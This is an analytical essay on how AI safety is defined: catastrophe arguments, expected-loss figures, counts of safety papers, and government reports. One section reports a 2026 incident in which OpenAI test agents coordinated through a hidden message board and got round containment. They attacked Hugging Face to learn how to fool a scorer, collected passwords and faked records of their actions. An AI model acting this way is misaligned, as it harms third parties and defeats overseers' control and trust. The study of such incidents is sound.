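*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defines research on the safety of machine learning (ML) as work meant to help society gain more from the technology, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". This definition gives some risks more weight but excludes none. Long-tail risks come from rare events. Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat the phrase as roughly another term for catastrophic risks, but rare events can also be small. One of the paper's examples is a stop sign printed on a shirt, which a self-driving car ought to ignore. Another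 is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped a trillion dollars off share values within minutes.

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), quoted by Harding and Kirk-Giannini, define the problem of AI safety more narrowly, saying that very advanced AI "may threaten the survival of the human species" or permanently take control of the future away from people. This describes a problem rather than a field, but treating it as the field's whole subject leaves out car crashes and biased lending. The researcher Richard Ngo, writing in 2020 about "AGI safety", was concerned with agents that are much more intelligent than humans and have goals that conflict with ours.

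### Scale, permanence, distance and aims

Definitions like these combine up to four restrictions. They may require the harm to be large, irreversible, in the distant future, or caused by the AI's own aims. Each restriction can apply without the others.

The flash crash was large, but most prices recovered the same day, and the trading systems were following their owners' strategies. The death caused by Uber's self-driving car in 2018 was irreversible, but it was one death, and it happened because the car failed to recognise a person. If an AI tutor in 2060 marked a class's essays too harshly and the school corrected the marks the next day, the harm would be distant in time but small, reversible and accidental. An agent that edits a test so that its faulty program passes is pursuing an aim nobody gave it, but a programmer can fix this in minutes.

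Restricting AI safety to harm from an AI's own aims would exclude a terrorist attack with a biological weapon made using a model, however many people died. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that people can cause severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy, and argue that a catastrophe doesn't require a conscious or hostile machine.

Sienicki and Sienicki also separate scale from irreversibility. They describe three existential outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people would be none of these if the survivors could rebuild. A permanent loss of influence, however, could happen while everyone stayed alive and prosperous, for example if people gradually handed decisions over to AI until they had no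 realistic way of taking them back.

The hardest restriction to defend is that the disaster must be far in the future, and some of the people most worried about catastrophe reject it. *Whose Safety?* quotes Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that extinction "is not something in the very distant future". A disaster's date matters for planning, but it doesn't determine whether preventing it is safety work. The definition also has to limit "irreversible" harm to harm from which a whole society can't recover, because every death is irreversible and the definition would otherwise cover any fatal accident.

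### The argument from extreme stakes

The usual case for concentrating on catastrophe can be set out like this:

1. Advanced AI could cause extreme harm, up to and including human extinction.
2. The probability of this is not negligible.
3. Few people work on preventing it, so extra work could achieve a lot.
4. Nobody could correct the failure afterwards, so the work has to come first.
5. Therefore, AI safety should be about preventing catastrophe.

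The claim about extreme harm often rests on two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Kasirzadeh (2024) explains in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The orthogonality thesis holds that an AI could combine any level of intelligence with any goal, so greater intelligence wouldn't guarantee good aims. Instrumental convergence means that the same intermediate steps are useful for very different goals. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill people because they could switch it off, or because their bodies contain useful material, without being hostile to them.

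The example describes a possible motive for harm, but extinction would take much more. People live all over the world, and some could adapt even to a terrible disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore break the route to catastrophe into steps. A failure has to have real effects, spread widely, continue despite attempts to stop it, cause a disaster across civilisation, and prevent recovery. They warn that evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest.

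Nobody can estimate the probability from past cases, and two people who differ only moderately about each step can disagree about whether the overall risk is negligible. If each of the five steps has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance. If each step has a 20% chance, the total is about 0.03%, roughly a hundred times lower. Other routes to catastrophe would add to either figure.

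The claim that catastrophic risk is neglected was stronger a few years ago. *Whose Safety?* reports that safety papers overtook ethics papers at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, although many safety papers have little to do with extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that some neglect may continue because competition rewards companies for being first. They cite Boeing, which pressured inspectors and made unsafe design choices in its 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors. Two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. An AI company in a similar race would gain from an early release but suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe.

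The claim that nobody could correct the failure is the most distinctive part of the argument. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that strict safety regulation nearly always follows a disaster. Such rules can prevent a repeat, but after an irreversible disaster there may be nobody left to write them. They also argue that people need time to find faults in safety methods. A mistaken proof of the four colour theorem, for instance, passed peer review and went unchallenged for years.

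Even so, smaller failures with similar causes may come before an irreversible disaster, and studying those failures is one of the main ways to prevent it.

### How much difference extra work would make

Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. If p is its probability and L is the number of deaths, the expected loss is

E = p × L

At a probability of 10%, the expected loss is 800 million deaths. At one in a million, it is still 8,000.

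A funder needs a different figure, because no single project removes the whole risk. If a project removes a fraction r of the risk, the number of deaths it prevents on average is

B = r × p × L

Suppose a research programme would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk, and spending the same money on safer medical AI would certainly save 20,000 lives.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Deaths the research prevents on average |
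|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 80,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | 8,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 800 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 0.8 |

At a probability of 1%, the expected loss is 4,000 times the number of lives the medical project would save, but the medical project is still the better choice. The research would save more lives only if the probability were above 2.5%. If it could remove 1% of the risk instead, it would save more at any probability above 0.025%. The comparison therefore depends as much on how much of the risk the research can remove as on how likely the catastrophe is, and both figures are guesses.

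The result also depends on whether we count people who don't yet exist, since existential risk concerns humanity's prospects as well as present lives. Counting a thousand future lives for every present one would lower the threshold from 2.5% to 0.0025%. With enough future lives, almost any probability would meet it, much as infinite severity makes every risk unacceptable in an engineer's calculation. We should be wary of the argument when it rests mostly on multiplying an enormous number by a tiny, unmeasured one.

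### A definition or a priority

Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that funders should put more effort into preventing catastrophe, not that smaller harms are outside AI safety. A hospital may be right to treat heart attacks before broken wrists, but both are medical problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition likewise allows preventing catastrophe to come first if that work has the most merit.

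A supporter of the catastrophe definition could reply that labels influence what people prioritize, so a broad definition would in practice weaken the priority given to preventing catastrophe. This may be true, but it is a claim about how funders and governments behave, and it needs evidence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also start from the influence of labels, but they conclude that the narrow definition is the harmful one.

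A better argument is that developers can reduce many ordinary harms by releasing a product, watching what goes wrong and repairing it, but they can't treat an irreversible disaster that way. People who work on preventing such disasters therefore need different methods and have to act on weaker evidence. That is a good reason to have a separate specialism with its own name, but "existential safety" is already a suitable one, so there is no need to reserve "AI safety" for it as well. The argument supports the emphasis in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition better than it supports a definition that excludes everything else.

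### Whether the scenarios are speculative

Many critics think catastrophic risk from advanced AI is too speculative to define a field. Kroll and colleagues reject questions of risk from "hypothetical future inventions", especially when these distract from how accidents arise in real systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), regard AI as a "normal" technology comparable to electricity and object to treating it like a separate species. According to an opinion article in Undark, there is "no obvious path" from models that predict the next word to an AI that could form a hostile intent or evade every effort to contain it.

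Sienicki and Sienicki accept part of this criticism. They say many scenarios depend on abilities nobody has yet demonstrated, or on social conditions that may never arise, and that people shouldn't mistake such scenarios for forecasts. But they deny that AI would need hostile intent to cause a catastrophe, so the absence of such intent in today's models is little reason to feel safe.

The charge is much stronger against the predicted outcome than against the mechanisms. No AI system has come close to ending civilisation, but AI agents already carry out long tasks, cheat to score well, and find security flaws that no human had reported. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that without sufficient safeguards the company's models can break into multiple computer systems, and that many other developers' models will soon be able to do the same.

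### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI reached that view after the events of July 2026. It had been testing how well several of its models could attack software, and had given them fewer safeguards than its public products. Each agent had to obtain secret data by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. Some of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of what followed.

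OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board they improvised on a shared internal service (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as a coordinator and gave out roughly a tenth of the assignments while it was active.

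According to a short summary of the investigation by Greenblatt (2026), the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports assumed that they wanted to steal the answers, but the agents found a way to work out the secret data for any task within four hours. They still expected the scorer to reject an answer if the records showed they had cheated. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

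The agents' behaviour varied. OpenAI quotes some that described the activity as unethical in their written reasoning and declined to take part. Another noted that its task didn't authorise harm to real infrastructure and paused, but continued when a different agent posted "GO".

OpenAI could have intervened much earlier. An agent left a note for other agents during a training run on 12 May, and later that month an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled an outage in early July didn't know about the board. Their staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. The agents had a new board by 8 July, but no alert led OpenAI to them until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

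OpenAI also had tools that it wasn't using in these tests. One was a system for monitoring models' reasoning. The company concluded that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in the best case by a factor of more than 100, when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

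### What the break-in shows about loss of control

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". For about 11 days, its agents organised themselves to pursue an aim that nobody had given them, and got round the barriers meant to contain them. Some abandoned their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, in real systems that are not superintelligent.

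In this incident, the agents were trying to get a better score on a test, not to take power. At least 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained faked records of what an agent had done, but these were small trials that were easy to notice. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI's customers lost no data, and the company stopped the agents after it noticed them. In Sienicki and Sienicki's sequence, the failure had real effects on another company but did not spread through society or defeat every attempt to stop it.

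Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that some people dismissed the story as marketing and claimed that software without intentions is nothing to worry about. It replies that OpenAI failed to notice for days that its models were attacking a partner, which would be an odd thing to advertise, and that a company under attack has little reason to care whether the attacker is sentient. The reply is convincing about the danger, but it doesn't show how much further a similar failure could go.

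The unused safeguards are only partly reassuring. Existing tools would probably have caught the agents sooner, but the company that owned them hadn't switched them on. Kroll and colleagues found the same thing in older disasters, where people knew about the hazards beforehand but organisational and economic pressures kept them from acting. If that pattern holds for advanced AI, preventing a catastrophe will require ordinary safety engineering as well as better-aligned models.

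The independent evidence is also incomplete. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, though they say these agents are often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so the estimates of what those safeguards would have prevented come only from OpenAI.

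### Where the ideas came from

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the intellectual tradition behind much of this concern. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their 2024 paper as an explanation of why so many people want to build AGI. Gebru and Torres trace this ambition to a group of overlapping movements, abbreviated as TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance people, and longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations. They connect the movements to eugenics, the attempt to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children.

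*Whose Safety?* applies their argument to AI safety. It traces the hope of utopia and the fear of apocalypse to the same belief in an immensely powerful technology, and argues that this fear has led members of these movements to try to build the technology first.

Ozy Brennan disagrees in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describing the beliefs as loosely connected and questioning whether the label is informative. The worry about machines is also older than some of these movements, such as longtermism. Kasirzadeh finds versions of it in the work of the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960.

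An idea's origins cannot show that it is false. If AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, that chance is the same whoever first raised the possibility. Criticism of the idea's origins has more force against the choice of what to count as a catastrophe. *Whose Safety?* argues that the scope of AI safety determines whose harm people call catastrophe and whose they call bias. A definition that includes only threats to the whole species would leave out the destruction of a single people, and the expected-loss calculation does not justify that exclusion.

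### Whether catastrophe distracts from present harm

Critics also argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already harming. In one example from *Whose Safety?*, an interviewer asked Tegmark about dangers such as biometric surveillance, and he replied that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called the prospect of machines replacing us as the most intelligent beings "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Even if both men are right about which threat is more serious, listeners could wrongly conclude that addressing bias can wait.

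There is some direct evidence that people remain concerned about present threats from AI after hearing apocalyptic warnings (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

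This is good evidence against the claim that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. It is weaker evidence about institutions, which have fixed budgets and limited time. The growth of safety papers relative to ethics papers doesn't settle the matter either. The ten conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so the number of ethics papers could have grown even as it fell relative to the number of safety papers. A proper test would be whether funders, companies or legislators cut their work on present harm when they started working on catastrophe.

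The critics also worry that companies benefit from a distant threat. The Undark article argues that it takes "far less sacrifice" for them to warn about a hypothetical danger than to deal with the harm their products do now. A company can warn about a danger in 2050 without changing anything it sells this year or spending money now to correct a biased product.

Concern about catastrophe can also hold a company back. After the break-in, OpenAI paused a form of training on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. But OpenAI did this after its models had attacked another company, when the danger was already real, so the example gives only limited support to the companies' defenders. Warnings deserve more credit when they commit a company to something outsiders can check now.

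### How smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, challenging the assumption in the dispute about distraction that present harm and catastrophe are separate problems. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, the risk comes from "abrupt large-scale events", such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, it comes from "a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions" that gradually weaken society until another event causes a collapse it can't recover from.

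Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative route to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a large total. In Kasirzadeh's imagined 2040, AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids. Constant surveillance discourages people from speaking freely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These problems make each other worse. A government that has lost the public's trust, for example, will find it harder to deal with a blackout or mass unemployment.

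The accumulative hypothesis requires damage to outpace repair for a long time, as an invented example shows. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 5 each year to disruptions caused by AI, and repairs 3. After 30 years it has 40 points left. A crisis that removes 50 points, which it would have survived at the start, now causes a collapse. If it could repair 5 points a year, its resilience would stay at 100 and it would survive the same crisis at any time. The hypothesis also requires the collapse to be permanent, which is hard to establish because societies have rebuilt after wars and economic depressions.

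If Kasirzadeh is right, some research on misinformation, surveillance and unemployment belongs to AI safety even under the catastrophe definition. These disruptions may also be easier to study than a takeover by superintelligence, because they have already begun. This reduces the disagreement between people who study present harm and people who fear extinction.

Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications, so the gap remains. A bank that unfairly refuses a few hundred loans probably does nothing to endanger civilisation. Even when such refusals contribute to a wider loss of trust, the catastrophe definition counts only that contribution, not the harm to the applicants.

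## What published research counts as safety

People may state one definition of AI safety but use another in their work, and their papers are a good place to check. Anyone who counts safety papers must first decide which papers are about safety, which complicates the check.

### A broad search

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tested the idea that AI safety is mainly about human extinction. They searched two academic databases for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a stage of the lifecycle, such as "design", "deploy" or "delete". The search had produced 2,666 papers by 1 November 2023, and following citations from 11 influential papers added another 117. They then removed papers that showed no clear concern with making AI safe and papers whose results applied only to one narrow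 use, which left 383.

The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, which are faulty or unusual data that cause a model to make mistakes. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which includes not understanding how a model reaches its decisions. The smallest group covered "undesirable behavior", such as agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. This group included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) adds that about two-thirds of the 383 papers proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk.

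The search terms partly explain this ranking. Statisticians call a method robust if it works well even with bad data, so a search for "robust" was bound to find many papers on noise and outliers. The review also left out forum posts and most preprints, where people who worry about extinction often publish.

The review shows less about the lifecycle. Its words for the stages included "model", "system", "data" and "train", and almost every machine learning paper uses at least one of them. Its words for decommissioning included "erase" and "delete", which also describe machine unlearning, where a trained model is made to forget particular data but isn't retired. The review sorts its papers by type of risk, so it doesn't show how many dealt with each stage.

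The ranking changed when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, added 1,397 papers from 35 safety laboratories and from individual researchers. System misspecification, which includes poor modelling choices and misleading benchmarks, replaced noise and outliers as the most common concern. Some of the change may come from the method, since they revised the categories and allowed each paper up to three. Both reviews found that the field studies many kinds of failure besides extinction.

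Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use their findings to argue for a broader field that treats AI safety as a branch of technological safety, alongside aviation and nuclear safety. In their view, equating AI safety with preventing extinction puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and gives the public the impression that safeguards matter only in extreme cases. It may also lead people who doubt the extinction scenarios to resist safety measures altogether.

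Kasirzadeh answers two objections to this proposal. The first is that repairs to today's systems won't work on a superintelligent one. Kasirzadeh replies that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict rules through decades of learning from failures, but this is a weak answer for a disaster that leaves no chance to learn. The second objection is that talk of extinction attracts attention and money. Kasirzadeh replies that such talk becomes harmful when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust, and that visible benefits now could help to justify long-term work. This is plausible, but a review of publications can't confirm it. The review is good evidence that extinction isn't the main subject of published safety research, but it can't settle whether extinction should be.

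### A narrow definition

*Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, is a much larger study and uses a narrower definition. It covers 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes: AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explanation, or everything else. A related model then read the safety and ethics papers more closely, removed those that treated safety or ethics as a side issue, and recorded each remaining paper's topic, its methods and the harms it discussed. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

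Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). They overtook ethics papers, which rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period.

Three topics made up 72% of the safety papers. The largest was interpretability, the attempt to understand how models work inside, followed by red-teaming and alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about the dangers that feature most in warnings of catastrophe. Of these, 14 concerned scheming and deception, 11 tested for dangerous capabilities, two concerned control (limiting the damage a misaligned model could do) and one concerned biological risk.

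About 94% of the safety papers used automated metrics, compared with 69% of the ethics papers. Around 1% of the safety papers studied people, 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% audited a system. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts.

### Which findings depend on the definition

Silva and Oduro chose a definition centred on highly capable models because AI companies use a similar one to decide which risks require action. This definition puts most work on discrimination and privacy in the ethics class, which lowers the share of safety papers that mention harm to people. A coding rule lowers the share further, because mentioning only "harmful content" or catastrophic risk did not count as mentioning harm to people. An abstract about preventing human extinction could therefore be excluded. For these reasons,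 the 11% figure is a poor guide to how many safety researchers want to protect people.

The definition doesn't explain why so few papers dealt with catastrophic dangers. It explicitly included misuse, loss of control and weapons, so it should have favoured such papers. It also doesn't explain the lack of evidence from real use, since researchers who study advanced models could also interview users or investigate accidents.

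The findings about race depend partly on the definition, but the vocabulary of each abstract does not, and the model recorded it separately. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. The others included studies showing that toxicity filters and alignment training can disadvantage speakers of African American English. These studies presented the harm as a matter of ethics, even though safety measures caused it.

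Silva and Oduro explain this pattern by drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats one kind of person as the standard for all humanity. The counts show that safety research pays almost no attention to race, but they can't establish why. The pattern could come from prejudice about whose lives matter, or from researchers writing for the conferences and colleagues they already know.

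### How reliable the labels are

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had a language model from another family relabel samples of the papers. The two sets of labels matched for 98% of papers on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics. They matched for 85% on whether the abstract mentioned harm to people, and for 85% on whether safety or ethics was a main concern.

Two models can often agree by chance if one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 for whether to keep a paper, 0.70 for whether it mentions harm and 0.46 for its main concern. The exact number of safety papers is therefore less certain than the finding that few of them mention harm to people.

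One author then judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and sided with the original label in 96 cases, or 73%. At the first stage the original label was right in only 12 of 30 disputes. All 18 mistakes were papers kept that didn't belong, and the second stage was designed to catch such papers. The author didn't examine papers on which both models agreed, so shared mistakes could remain. Both models also worked from the same instructions, so their agreement shows that they applied the definition consistently but doesn't show that the definition was right.

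### How another definition changes the count

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, covers many of the same conferences but also counts general work on robustness as safety. Silva and Oduro compared its labels with their own. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, they classed only 27% as safety under the narrow definition, 31% as reliability and explanation, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. The two studies agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as ethics.

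The lifecycle definition would change the count in another way, because it would accept most of the ethics papers. Adding the safety and ethics papers together gives a rough idea of the result. For example, 3,532 of the 6,408 combined papers (55%) mentioned harm to people, of which 246 were safety papers and 3,286 were ethics papers.

| | Safety papers only | Safety and ethics papers together |
|---|---|---|
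| Number of papers | 2,182 | 6,408 |
| Share of accepted papers, 2020 | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Share of accepted papers, 2025 | 6.4% | 12.4% |
| Mention harm to people or groups | 11% | 55% |
| Use automated metrics | 94% | 77% |
| Use data from participants | 1% | 7% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| Control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The combined figures are approximate, because some ethics papers are about legitimacy or moral theory and don't aim to prevent harm. Even so, the choice of definition determines whether a minority or a majority of safety papers mention harm to people. It makes much less difference to how researchers gather evidence, since most papers in either column rely on automated scores and few study a system in use.

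Published safety research is mostly model-centred. Someone who fears extinction and someone who wants a more dependable chatbot may both study a model's internal workings, or look for prompts that get past its training. Readers often can't tell from the abstract which concern a researcher has, since 37% of safety abstracts described no harm. The focus on models has persisted as topics have changed. Work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, testing or constraining them rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 figures come from only 34 papers.

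Models are easier to study than hospitals or banks, and an automated score is easy to produce and compare, even when it measures safety poorly. Researchers may therefore study models without believing that safety is a property of a model. But a conference that accepts such papers as safety research is applying the model-centred definition, regardless of how its call for papers defines safety.

### What the conferences miss

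Main conference programmes leave out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and forum posts. This omission most affects the count of 28 papers on catastrophic dangers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalogue compiled by people in the field, covers preprints and AI Alignment Forum posts. For 2025 alone, it lists 34 papers on testing capabilities, 13 on testing autonomy and 6 on testing knowledge of biological and chemical weapons.

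These numbers aren't directly comparable with Silva and Oduro's, because the categories differ and a paper on testing capabilities may not involve dangerous ones. The compilers also spent only about two hours on each entry, and a commenter found that a language model appeared to have invented three titles listed for one group and a critique of its work. The catalogue is still good evidence that much of the work on catastrophic dangers doesn't appear in conference programmes.

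One reason is that conferences are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". Others told David Krueger that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, or that they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper.

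Companies also withhold research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. Another former researcher there said claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. If these accounts are right, the most worrying results are the most likely to go unpublished.

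Including all this work would raise the share of research on catastrophe, but much of it, such as tests of whether a model knows how to make a weapon, would still be model-centred. Control research and incident investigations are the clearer exceptions, because they also examine safeguards and organisations. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in is one such investigation, and a count of conference papers would miss it.

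### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller also asked whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and selected 6,442 on safety or ethics, first using lists of keywords, such as "jailbreaking" for safety and "racial bias" for ethics, and then a language model. A paper that matched only one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and one that matched both counted as mixed. They classified authors the same way, then mapped who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

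*Mind the Gap!* reports that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, but this figure appears to leave out mixed authors, who made up 51% of the authors on the map. About 73.5% of safety authors' links were to other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' links were to other ethics authors. For every 100 links between the two fields, these rates imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. That puts 491 of 591 links within a field, which matches the reported 83.1% without counting any links to mixed authors.

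Specialists' links stay within their own field more often than the roughly 50% expected if they had chosen one another at random. But only half the authors are specialists. The other half used terms from both fields, though a single keyword in one abstract was enough to classify an author as mixed.

The evidence that only a few people connect the fields is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics specialists, and the best-connected 5% lie on 88%. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figures were still 53% and 86%. A few prolific authors connect the whole network, so their position on these chains is little evidence about the divide between safety and ethics.

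Measuring distance gives a similar result. Chains of up to five links connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But they connect only 15% of pairs of ethics specialists, so ethics researchers are poorly connected to each other as well as to safety researchers.

AI ethics and AI safety research may be converging in subject matter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software to compare the meaning of abstracts from each field and found that the two sets had become more alike, mainly because safety abstracts had moved towards ethics. They caution that AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose more similar. The fields can also study the same problem for different reasons. When nobody can explain a model, ethics researchers want a rejected loan applicant to get an explanation they can act on, while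 safety researchers want to monitor and control the model.

### Shared beliefs and shared money

Co-authorship doesn't show what researchers believe. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions. Many of the community's ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. A student might meet these ideas in a reading group, then take a job at an AI company and keep reading safety research on the community's forums.

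Ahmed and colleagues also report that in 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which depended on a cryptocurrency exchange, paid for many of the community's projects. The fund closed when the exchange went bankrupt, but the community survived. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, another funder with ties to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so this account comes from within the same network. Transformer warns that funders and researchers who live and work in the same few places can mistake groupthink for truth.

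When someone shared the paper's abstract and introduction on the forum LessWrong, a reader complained that they were hard to follow and didn't state the main point. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, gives more direct evidence of whether the community thinks alike. Many of the experts saw takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but more of them opposed such standard views than the interviewer had expected. Seventeen people can't represent a whole field, but their answers show that shared forums and funders haven't produced agreement even on the basic threat.

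Funding may help explain why people who worry about catastrophe produce so much research on models. Transformer describes a recent surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what each part of a model does. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, calls that interest "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Interpretability is also the largest topic among the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted. But Hendrycks is a critic of this research, and the conference counts don't record who funded each paper.

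## What governments and AI companies count as safety

A legal definition of safety, unlike a researcher's choice of label, determines which companies have duties and which events they must report. Governments have mostly used the word "safety" for the dangers of very capable models. They regulate many other harms from AI, usually under other names.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, is the closest governments have to a shared account of AI safety. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers only general-purpose AI, so it excludes a program that only scores loan applications, even if that program treats people unfairly. The restriction is also open to Dobbe's objection that nobody can judge the safety of a general-purpose system without knowing its use.

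Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from inventing facts to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such as job losses and a decline in people's ability to think critically, come from widespread use of AI. The aim is to help institutions respond in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of each risk, the same two quantities engineers use.

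The first edition, in 2025, also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The second leaves these out and concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This differs from the catastrophe definition because it includes harms that are neither enormous nor irreversible, such as the risk that a small share of people who use AI companion apps become lonelier and see less of others.

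Bengio and colleagues chose the narrower focus because policymakers most need help where evidence is most limited, and other bodies, including a new United Nations scientific panel, are assessing the broader effects of AI. That division of labour is sensible, but it doesn't imply that bias is unrelated to safety. The senior advisers included Alondra Nelson, Arvind Narayanan and the safety engineer John McDermid, who hold very different views of what safety means. Even so, a minister who relies on the second edition for an overview of AI safety will find a section on cyberattacks but none on discrimination.

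### Summits and renamed institutes

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments stated that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", including misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. They also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The wording allows for safety risks away from the frontier but emphasises those at it.

Later meetings gave safety less attention. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a shift towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. India called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. In a foreword to the second *International AI Safety Report*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and to how ready institutions are, and calls fair access to computing power and data essential. This goes beyond even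 the lifecycle definition, since a village without access to AI isn't being harmed by it. In another foreword to the same report, the British minister Kanishka Narayan writes of "security, opportunity and growth".

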